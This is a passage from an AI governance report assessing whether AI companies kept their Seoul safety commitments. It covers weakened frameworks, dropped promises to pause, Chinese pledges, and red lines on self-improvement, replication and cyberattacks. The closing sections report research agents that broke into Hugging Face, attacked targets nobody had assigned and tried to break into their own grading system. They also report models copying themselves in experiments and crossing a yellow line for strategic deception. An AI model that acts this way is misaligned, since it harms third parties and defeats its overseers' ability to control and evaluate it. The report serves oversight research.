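| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| Not published | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |

IBM summarised the AI governance practices it already had, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some sources count these documents as keeping the Seoul promises and so report six companies in breach, while others, such as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, don't count them and report eight.

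The number of companies that have published a framework has hardly changed since the deadline. Of the signatories missing from METR's earlier list, only NVIDIA later published one. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, still counted twelve developers with a framework in September 2026, nineteen months after the Paris summit.

A company that trains no frontier models might say that it has nothing to assess, because the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This could excuse IBM or Samsung, but it is less convincing for Mistral, which presents itself as a leading developer. In reply to a later report that gave it a failing grade for safety, Mistral told Axios that its models are open-weight and that its customers can add whatever controls they need. But the signatories made no exception for open-weight models, and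 Meta published a framework while releasing the weights of its own models.

Publication is also the easiest promise to check, and some companies that published still fell short on others. The Midas Project, an American non-profit that monitors AI companies' policies, ran a Seoul Commitment Tracker. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025) carries the group's announcement from the week after the summit. The group found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had missed at least one component of the promise. This is compatible with METR's longer list of publishers, because a company could publish a policy and still miss another component.

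### Studies of compliance

The fullest study of whether AI companies keep their promises covers an earlier set of commitments, which the White House obtained in 2023 and many of the same companies signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. It scores 16 companies on each, using only what they had published by the end of 2024.

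The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. A company with excellent but secret security would also score zero, so the figure may understate what companies do, but it shows how little an outsider can confirm. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any evidence, and the White House created no mechanism for monitoring them. The Seoul text is better in this respect because the companies promised a public document by a fixed date.

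In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) of the non-profit SaferAI assessed how much all twelve frameworks commit the companies to. They used 65 weighted criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best provision from the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

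Low totals are unsurprising, since the researchers deliberately chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. The individual findings are more useful, because some of them match promises in the Seoul text:

- On thresholds, every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them.
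- On stopping, most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision.
- On responsibility, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

G42's framework came third, but SaferAI had helped G42 write it, so that grade deserves some caution. The researchers also graded only the documents, so a detailed framework would score well and a thin one badly, however careful the company was in practice.

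xAI shows how far a framework and a company's conduct can diverge. Its draft of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which, according to Stelling and colleagues, exceeded those thresholds on cyber evaluations. xAI published no model card, the usual report of a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. The final framework came out in August without the thresholds. The draft may not have committed xAI to anything, and the company may have had other reasons for the change. But if a company can remove a threshold after its model has passed it, the threshold did not limit that model.

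The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Mistral failed because it had no framework. No company received an overall grade above C+.

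As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out, the institute has long campaigned for stronger action against catastrophic risk, and several reviewers, including Stuart Russell, share its concerns. A panel of industry executives would probably have graded more generously. But SaferAI, using a different method, also ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest and found large gaps in their frameworks.

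Companies also promised at Seoul to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers each year on what they disclose about their models, suggests that openness has declined. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a transparency report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. This evidence is indirect, because companies did not promise at Seoul to answer Stanford's questions and the index covers much besides severe risks.

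### How the frameworks have changed

Companies can revise their frameworks, so a grade applies only to the version the researchers read. Zhu collected 43 versions from the twelve developers and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments. If these additions count as changes too, those 230 changes make up just under half of the total.

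Zhu then checked whether each company's own account of a revision disclosed the changes in it. For 64% of the changes, the account either omitted the change or mentioned only the general type of commitment involved. The share was 30% when counting only complete omissions. Companies did not fully announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

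At Seoul, companies promised to be transparent about changes to their frameworks and to give their reasons. A general explanation of why a framework changed probably meets the letter of that promise, but readers can't learn from it which commitments were removed.

No second person coded the changes, a weakness Zhu acknowledges. Language models from Anthropic, one of the companies under study, did the first coding and the reliability checks. Their codings agreed well on whether a commitment had weakened but less well on whether the company had announced the change, so the finding about weakening is firmer.

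### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally contained the best-known promise to stop. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if a model reached the next level before the safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outruns its safety procedures.

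Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that unconditional promise. Anthropic would not now pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", and its first chapter consists of recommendations for the whole industry. The company now plans to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and to have outsiders review some of the reports.

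Anthropic (2026) said the new version would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. One of its executives was blunter, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to binding itself in advance. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

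That is close to the enforcement view, and it comes from a company that had done more than most to show that promises could work. The argument has some merit, because a developer that stops alone also loses influence over how the technology develops. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and could have predicted that they would continue. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when that harm had become more likely.

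Zhu's comparison of versions 2.2 and 3.0 shows that Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. In its announcement, the company explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but it did not list the changes. For example, it did not mention that it had removed a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published three more versions by the end of May 2026, each with a marked-up comparison that shows every edit, but it published no such comparison for version 3.0, the largest of these revisions.

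Critics can fairly accuse Anthropic of abandoning the substance of what it signed at Seoul, but they would struggle to prove a breach. The paragraph on stopping has no exception for a company whose rivals are ahead, so Anthropic's new condition is hard to reconcile with it. But the preamble lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly, and Anthropic did.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

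OpenAI made a similar change ten months earlier, in April 2025. The second version of its Preparedness Framework added an exception under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that a rival's release could raise the danger to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would do little to reduce it.

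OpenAI can use the clause only if it confirms that the situation has really changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, judges that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's new policy. OpenAI still promises not to deploy models with "High" capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", in wording that METR quotes, but the clause changes how much protection might count as sufficient.

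The condition about staying ahead of the rival is weaker than it sounds. If a competitor released a model that helps with cyberattacks and has no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own protections and still be more careful than the competitor. A third company with a similar clause could then move to a level of protection between the two. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry over time.

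OpenAI's changes to other promises drew less outside attention. In the first version, it promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". Zhu found that only an optional clause on outside evaluation remains in the second, and that none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentions this. Of the 42 material changes between the two versions, 30 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment and two strengthened one.

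Google DeepMind and Meta have moved in the same direction. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four companies have weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, some by making them conditional on what competitors do. METR had found eight frameworks that included conditions for halting development. These four companies wrote half of them, and Magic, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote the rest. Promises to pause seem to have lasted longer at the latter group, whose members are mostly further from having a model that would trigger a halt.

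### The legal effect of a public promise

It would be hard to sue a company for breaking the Seoul commitments. The signatories described them as voluntary and received nothing in return, whereas a contract usually requires an exchange. But a company can still be liable for what it tells the public.

In the United States, the most likely way to hold a company to its safety framework is the law against deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. According to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), the FTC needs to show only that a company's claims are misleading, not that the company meant to deceive or that anyone believed it. The FTC can then ask a court to order the company to stop. The paper deals with AI products that don't work as advertised. To apply the same law to a safety framework, the FTC would probably also have to show that the framework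 mattered to customers when they chose the product. Investors can sue on similar grounds if a company misleads them, although American courts often dismiss lawsuits over vague or aspirational statements.

If a company writes that it tests every model for biological risks before release, and it doesn't, it has made a false statement of fact. But if it promises to pause at a certain threshold and changes that policy before any model gets there, that usually isn't deception, unless the company never intended to pause or kept advertising the promise after dropping it. Anthropic probably reduced its legal risk by announcing version 3.0 openly. A company that quietly stopped following a framework still on its website would face much more legal risk.

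State law can go further, since California now fines large developers that break their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation, and the vagueness they criticise would make a violation harder to prove. A regulator can show that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but can hardly show that it failed to do something it "may consider". Liability therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make them vaguer, which is easier than keeping them.

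### What signing changed

Signing appears to have changed little, if anything, for the three developers that already had frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs the year before, and Google DeepMind published its first version a few days before the summit. When OpenAI signed, its vice president of global affairs described the commitments as promoting practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". All three have since weakened their promises to pause.

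The other publishers are better evidence for the signature view. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, so no more than five had one when the year began. By about the Paris deadline there were eleven. It is very unlikely that so many companies published within a few weeks of each other by chance, and all twelve of Zhu's developers had signed. Companies that already intended to write a framework may have been more willing to sign, and some were also preparing for European rules. Even so, the deadline very probably made several of them publish earlier, and perhaps led some to publish that otherwise would not have. Magic may be an exception, because it joined after the first sixteen and could have written its policy before it signed.

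Publishing a framework does not in itself constrain a company. None of these studies identifies a training run that a company cancelled, or a model that it delayed or withheld, because of what it had signed at Seoul, though they weren't designed to find one. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the commitments changed what they did. Until companies do so, the public evidence shows at most that signing led eight or nine of them to write down rules they had not published before.

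## What the promises of Chinese companies add

No Chinese company published a safety framework after the Seoul summit, but three signed the Seoul commitments and seventeen signed a similar pledge at home in December 2024. Whether Chinese companies keep these promises matters to American developers. According to the Future of Life Institute, in June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Chinese promises could help meet that condition if outsiders could tell whether the companies keep them.

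### Which Chinese companies signed at Seoul

Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original signatories. The UK government drew attention to this when it announced that leading companies, "including from China and the UAE", had promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, described MiniMax as a developer of multimodal models and character-based chatbots, and Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI as a specialist in open-source models.

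Singer suggested that Paris could be a turning point if more Chinese companies signed and published frameworks. Two signed ten days later, but the UK government's list of signatories had not changed again by June 2026. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot and Xiaomi were still not on it.

Those six companies, along with Zhipu and MiniMax, would appear on almost any current list of leading Chinese developers. 01.AI, the third signatory, probably wouldn't, so the Seoul commitments cover about a quarter of the group.

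Some of the companies that did not sign have invested in those that did. MLex names Alibaba and Tencent as backers of both Zhipu and MiniMax, and Xiaomi as a backer of Zhipu. An investor could press a company to keep its promise, but the promise does not cover the investor's own models.

### The missing frameworks

All three Chinese signatories missed the deadline for publishing a framework, and none appeared on METR's December 2025 list of companies that had published one. MiniMax and 01.AI could hardly have written one in the three days between signing and the summit, but they have had ample time since.

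In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, Zhipu chose the option "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The institute did not assess MiniMax or 01.AI, so the evidence about them is older. However, the Oxford study's September 2026 count of companies with published frameworks was no higher than METR's, which included no Chinese company. All three companies were very probably still in breach more than eighteen months after the deadline.

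Zhipu also told the institute that it has an internal plan for keeping advanced AI controllable, but had not published it because the field was developing rapidly and the solutions were still uncertain. This is a weak reason for missing a deadline the company had accepted. The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach as the science changes, and the developers that did publish faced the same uncertainty.

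### The Chinese industry pledge

Chinese companies have made a second set of promises, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, announced them in December 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry consortium that the ministry guides, led the work. The seventeen signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Zhipu, so the pledge covers several leading developers that did not sign at Seoul.

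Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text, because the two share some identical language. He sees a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an international idea before moving closer to the original. For example, the Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it joined the British-led Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

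The table compares the Seoul commitments with the Chinese pledge as its organisers revised it in July 2025.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Assign responsibility for managing severe risks | Set up safety teams |
| Testing | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Test models for safety, including by red teaming |
| Thresholds | Set levels at which a severe risk is intolerable, and make breaches possible to assess | "Proactively define realistic safety risk baselines" |
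| When a model reaches a threshold | Neither develop nor deploy it unless the company can reduce the risk enough | No corresponding promise |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect data and infrastructure, with regular penetration tests |
| Transparency | Publish a framework and explain how the company carries it out | Disclose models' capabilities and limitations |
| Open-source models | No separate clause | Adopt appropriate safety measures |
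| Outsiders | Explain their part in checking the company's work | Take part in international dialogue and share good practice |

The two texts are most similar on testing and differ most on when a company must stop. The pledge's "baseline" could mean a level of danger that no model may exceed, or equally a minimum standard for filtering illegal content. Even under the stricter meaning, the pledge does not specify what a company must do with a model that fails. DeepSeek could test a model, find that it gives dangerous help with a pathogen, disclose this publicly and release the model anyway. That would violate the spirit of the pledge, but it would be hard to identify a specific clause that DeepSeek had broken.

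The July 2025 revision did little to close this gap. Concordia AI reported from the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth, which had promised to advance research on frontier safety, now also commits companies to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to assess the misuse of AI in high-risk scenarios, but the revision defines neither phrase. The seventh, on international dialogue, is new.

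Five companies joined the original seventeen, but none is a frontier developer. They are the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE.

Sources disagree about whether DeepSeek took part in the renewal. AI Frontiers reports that it was "conspicuously absent". But Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as additions to a group that included DeepSeek, and the Future of Life Institute lists the revised pledge among DeepSeek's commitments. DeepSeek may have stayed listed on the organisers' website without reaffirming the pledge in Shanghai. Its absence from the event would be a sign of waning interest, but nobody has reported a formal withdrawal.

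Nobody seems to check whether companies comply with the pledge. CAICT has published short summaries of 43 practices that companies use to implement it, but Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to show what any one company does. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which hosted the release of the revised text, had no staff or budget of its own when AI Frontiers examined it in 2025.

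China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls the original pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence" between China and the West. One source of confusion is the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". An English reader may take a promise about *anquan* to concern loss of control, while the company that signed it may have been thinking about data leaks. The pledge's emphasis on data and infrastructure supports this criticism. But the criticism doesn't apply to the whole pledge, because the commitments on red teaming and on disclosing models' limitations are close to the Seoul versions under either translation.

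### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025 Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a much closer Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework. It offers guidance to developers of general-purpose models on seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems.

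For these dangers, the framework uses two kinds of threshold. The first is an early-warning indicator, or yellow line. A developer can release a model below this line as usual, but if a model is above it, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards and control the release. The second is a red line, at which the developer should suspend development or deployment, a step the industry pledge leaves out. The two lines come from an earlier proposal by the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, who argues that safety should improve in proportion to capability. He calls this the "45-degree law", after the line on a graph where the two rise together.

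The laboratory tested 18 Chinese and foreign models against these thresholds and found none above a red line. No model reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or strategic deception, and most models crossed it for persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out that most models were above the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons. These tests date from mid-2025, and models have improved greatly since then, so the results are weak evidence of how close today's models are to a red line.

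Foreign researchers could follow the methods. The laboratory ran its tests on Inspect, software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Jack Clark of Anthropic noted that the work closely resembled British and American evaluations. Concordia AI has since set up its own monitoring platform, and its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

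The link between the scientists' Beijing statement and written thresholds is also clearer in the framework than in any company's rules. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, urged ministers to agree on international red lines and cited the five from Beijing as a model, naming deception and autonomous replication among them. He also asked for tests that give early warning and for agreed responses when a model crosses a threshold. Fourteen months later Concordia AI published the framework, which contains all three elements and was written with a laboratory whose staff had signed the scientists' statements.

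But no Chinese company is known to have adopted the Shanghai text. A year after its publication, the Future of Life Institute found no framework at Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba. A company that wanted to keep its Seoul promise could have adapted the text in a few weeks, so a lack of Chinese-language templates cannot explain the delay.

### What Zhipu has tested

Zhipu and its leaders have signed more red-line statements and safety pledges than any other frontier developer, Chinese or American, so it should be the best example for anyone who believes that signatures matter.

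Zhipu's published testing is much thinner. The Future of Life Institute examined GLM-5, which Zhipu released in early 2026, and found no details of any evaluation for biological or chemical risk. Zhipu did report that the model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark of whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The institute did not count this as risk assessment, presumably because Zhipu presented the score as an achievement. Anthropic ran the same benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 to help assess whether the model's cyber abilities had become more dangerous. For Zhipu's score to serve the same purpose, the company would have to say what score would worry it and what it would do then.

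Zhipu reported in its survey answers that it commissioned no external safety testing before the release. It also reported that its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Zhang Peng signed the Beijing statement, which calls for developers to spend at least a third of their research budget on safety. A team of that size is unlikely to account for a third of the research spending at a company that trains frontier models, although other teams may also work on safety.

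Other answers from Zhipu are more favourable. It said it had released the same version of the model that went through final safety evaluations, whereas Google DeepMind had made small changes after testing. Zhipu also said it has an emergency plan with a named commander, has held a live drill, and requires staff to notify a regulator if a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI reported no written policy requiring such notification. These are Zhipu's own claims, and the notification rule is difficult to assess because the company has not published the limit that would trigger it.

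The next table compares Zhipu with the two other Chinese companies in the index, neither of which signed at Seoul.

| | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments | Yes | No | No |
| Signed the Chinese pledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published a safety framework | No | No | No |
| Answered the 2026 survey | Yes | No | No |
| Grade for risk assessment | F | F | F |
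| Grade for safety frameworks | D− | D− | F |
| Overall score (maximum 4.3) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

Zhipu and Alibaba are almost level, so the Seoul signature seems to have made little difference to what reviewers could find. The similarity is more striking because the reviewers gave all three companies some credit for commitments they had signed. The main visible difference between the two is that Zhipu answers questions.

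CAICT has also tested Zhipu's models. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in the translation newsletter ChinAI, the academy assessed fifteen models in July 2025: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes all fifteen as open-source coding models. CAICT placed one in its lowest risk category, three in the next and nine at medium risk; the other two were presumably at high risk. CAICT anonymizes most of the results it reports, so outsiders often can't use its tests to hold a particular company to its promise.

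### Promises about open-weight models

Zhipu, like DeepSeek and many other Chinese developers, releases the weights of its main models, which limits what the Seoul promise can achieve. The promise depends on a company watching how close a model is to a threshold and acting if the model reaches it. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can act at any time by tightening the filters, removing a feature, or switching the model off for everyone. Once it has published the weights, it can take these steps only on the copy it runs itself.

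Suppose a company sets its cyber threshold at 60% on some benchmark and releases a new model because it scores 45%. Six months later, researchers connect the model to better tools and it scores 65%. If the model is available only through the company's servers, the company can withdraw it the same day. If the weights are public, thousands of people may already have copies, and some will have trained the model further so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Those copies will still work after the company announces that it has withdrawn the model.

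Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours, and that it has tested this. The claim may well be true for Zhipu's own service, but it cannot apply to a copy of GLM-5 on somebody else's computer.

The government can't recall the weights either. It could punish the developer and order Chinese websites to remove a model, but it couldn't delete copies abroad. In a 2023 speech that MIRI quotes, China's UN ambassador said that mankind must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", but nobody has that ability with an open-weight model.

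A promise not to release a dangerous model is still meaningful. For an open-weight developer, it is the only part of the Seoul promise on deployment that can do much good, so the tests before release have to be stricter. The company has to leave a margin for later improvements in tools and test the model as an attacker would use it, with the safeguards removed and extra training on the dangerous task.

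OpenAI trained gpt-oss, its own open-weight model, specifically on biological and cyber tasks and published a paper on the results. Zhipu reported similar tests in only one area, deception and autonomy. It deserves credit for covering one of the less common concerns in company frameworks, but it reported no such tests for weapons or cyberattacks, where a stranger with a downloaded copy could do the most harm.

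Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Chinese pledge has a clause on open-source models, but the clause calls only for "appropriate" measures. If it required developers to run tests like OpenAI's before publishing any weights, the pledge would be stronger than the Seoul commitments on open-weight releases, which Chinese companies favour.

### Whether the signatures matter in China

Supporters of company commitments can argue that even broken ones have a practical benefit, because a signature gives people in different countries shared wording and a reason to ask questions. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, seven signed at Seoul, and five of those answered the 2026 survey. The two that had not signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not answer. Zhipu answered both the 2026 survey and the previous one (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

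That is a small sample, and signing may not explain why companies answered. xAI signed at Seoul and answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and Mistral signed but did not answer in 2026. Zhipu's leaders had already joined the scientists' dialogues, so the company might have replied without signing. The evidence for a shared vocabulary is better, because the Chinese pledge repeats language from Seoul and the Shanghai framework uses British software to test for the same dangers. Chinese and foreign evaluators could compare results without first agreeing on what they were measuring.

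Sceptics would answer that the companies give up nothing by making these promises, because the Chinese state decides what they may release. The Future of Life Institute describes a system in which companies register their algorithms, pass security assessments before deployment and label AI-generated content. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service, removal from app stores and loss of licences. Technical standards that are formally voluntary are compulsory in practice, because regulators use them to judge whether a company has complied with the law. A company under these rules would give far more weight to a regulator than to a document it signed in Seoul.

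Zhipu's conduct fits this account fairly well. It has promised to notify regulators, but not the public, of an unacceptable risk. The institute's reviewers attributed Zhipu's grade for frameworks largely to Chinese regulation, and called its habit of deferring to government guidance on the most serious risks "complete passivity". The state may have even more control over DeepSeek, which Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports is now partly state-owned.

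The weakness of the sceptical view is that the state does not yet regulate most of what the red lines cover. The institute found no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addresses frontier risks or sets out how to assess them. A draft standard from Shanghai mentions biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but its detailed requirements cover only assistance with cyberattacks. Shenzhen requires assessments for high-risk applications, but not for Zhipu's models, which come from Beijing. CAICT itself notes, in a report summarised by Concordia AI, that Chinese tests focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks. Chinese regulators can therefore stop a model that produces forbidden political content, but they have no settled procedure for deciding whether a model is too capable at designing pathogens.

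Chinese regulators may also lack the expertise to evaluate frontier models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both China and the United States, authority over AI and the ability to evaluate frontier models often belong to different bodies. This is changing in China. In February 2026 CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, and the national standards committee has a new working group on AI safety. Because the industry ministry backs both CAICT and the pledge, the government could turn the pledge into a requirement fairly quickly, as it did with industry recommendations on algorithms and deepfakes.

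No Chinese company is known to have delayed, changed or withheld a model because of either set of promises, so for now the sceptics have the better account of what these companies obey. But supporters of the commitments are more persuasive about how the signatures can be used. Because three Chinese companies signed at Seoul, an American negotiator can ask Beijing why those companies have not published what they promised, without asking China to accept a new principle.

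Foreign customers could ask the same question, and their opinion increasingly matters. The Asia Society reports that Chinese developers earn little at home from text models and general assistants, and depend on foreign demand for growth. A European bank buying access to GLM-5 could make a published framework a condition of the contract. But its leverage is limited, because the bank could download the weights and run the model itself if Zhipu refused.

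## What companies did when their models came near the red lines

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted or postponed training in 2026 and publicly explained why. No Chinese developer is known to have held back a model because of a promise, so these American cases are the best evidence of what makes a frontier developer stop. Judging whether the scientists' statements played any part requires knowing how close the models had come to each Beijing line and what the companies did next. There is plenty of evidence on self-improvement and cyberattacks but much less on the other three lines.

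### Self-improvement

The Beijing line, as IDAIS published it, rules out self-improvement "without explicit human approval and assistance". Self-improvement here includes building a more capable successor, which frontier developers now hope to automate. They call this recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, and those successors do the same.

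On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. By mid-August, its research staff's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

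The Beijing wording requires both human approval and assistance, and the intern still depends on both. People at OpenAI set the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Over the previous six months, staff also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning.

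The remaining tasks succeeded without intervention. This matters on the strict reading of the line, which forbids a system that can improve itself on its own, even if staff are watching. But a few hours' work is a small part of building a frontier model, so the intern doesn't seem to cross the line on either reading.

The 2028 target is harder to reconcile with the text. An automated researcher that needs only supervision would still have human approval but might no longer need human assistance. If it could produce a better model than itself, it would cross the line on the strict reading as soon as it worked. OpenAI has kept the target date, though it acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and that a rapid version may not be worth pursuing.

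Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, with people supervising. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company's analysis of 17 September also found that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its research computing power in the week of 13 to 20 July. Neither percentage shows whether Claude could have done the work without help. But a person who supervises a project Claude leads is mainly giving approval, and may be giving little assistance.

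Human approval can also become cursory. The Next Web reported in June, in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, that human code review had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic because Claude was producing more code than people could easily check. Such a company has a commercial reason to make review faster. A reviewer who accepts hundreds of changes a day still gives explicit approval, so the company could comply with the Beijing wording even after approval no longer protected anyone.

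Neither company has treated self-improvement as something to avoid. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, read the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concluded that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

### Replication

The red line on self-replication is the only one that researchers have said a model has already crossed. In December 2024, a group at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves without human help. Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The group concluded that frontier systems had crossed this line.

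That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The researchers gave the models suitable tools and asked them to make the copies, which is arguably a form of approval. The copies also stayed on equipment the researchers controlled. A model escaping from a company would have to get past the company's security, obtain computers elsewhere and keep running there unnoticed.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the steps of self-replication separately in April 2025. The best model it tried, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well in 15 of 20 groups of tasks but struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running reliably. The institute judged that models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. By the end of that year, it reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60%. Current models are much more capable than any of these,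 so the earlier judgment offers little reassurance about them.

Because both models were open-weight, the Beijing line could have limited Meta or Alibaba only before release, when nobody had yet run the test.

### Cyberattacks

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI, the activity came from one of several research models that it had begun training in May and June and did not intend to release. A rule that restricted only public releases would therefore not have covered the incident. It is a good example of why the Oxford scientists had asked for demonstrations of safety before training as well as before deployment.

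The best-known outside assessment is *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive. He writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. He notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

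The Beijing line concerns attacks that a system can carry out on its own and that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The July attack clearly meets the first condition but, on Amodei's account, not the second. By his forecast, a system would clearly cross the line between March and September 2027. Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI and was arguing for a slowdown, so he had reasons to stress the danger. But he also described similar, less severe incidents at his own company.

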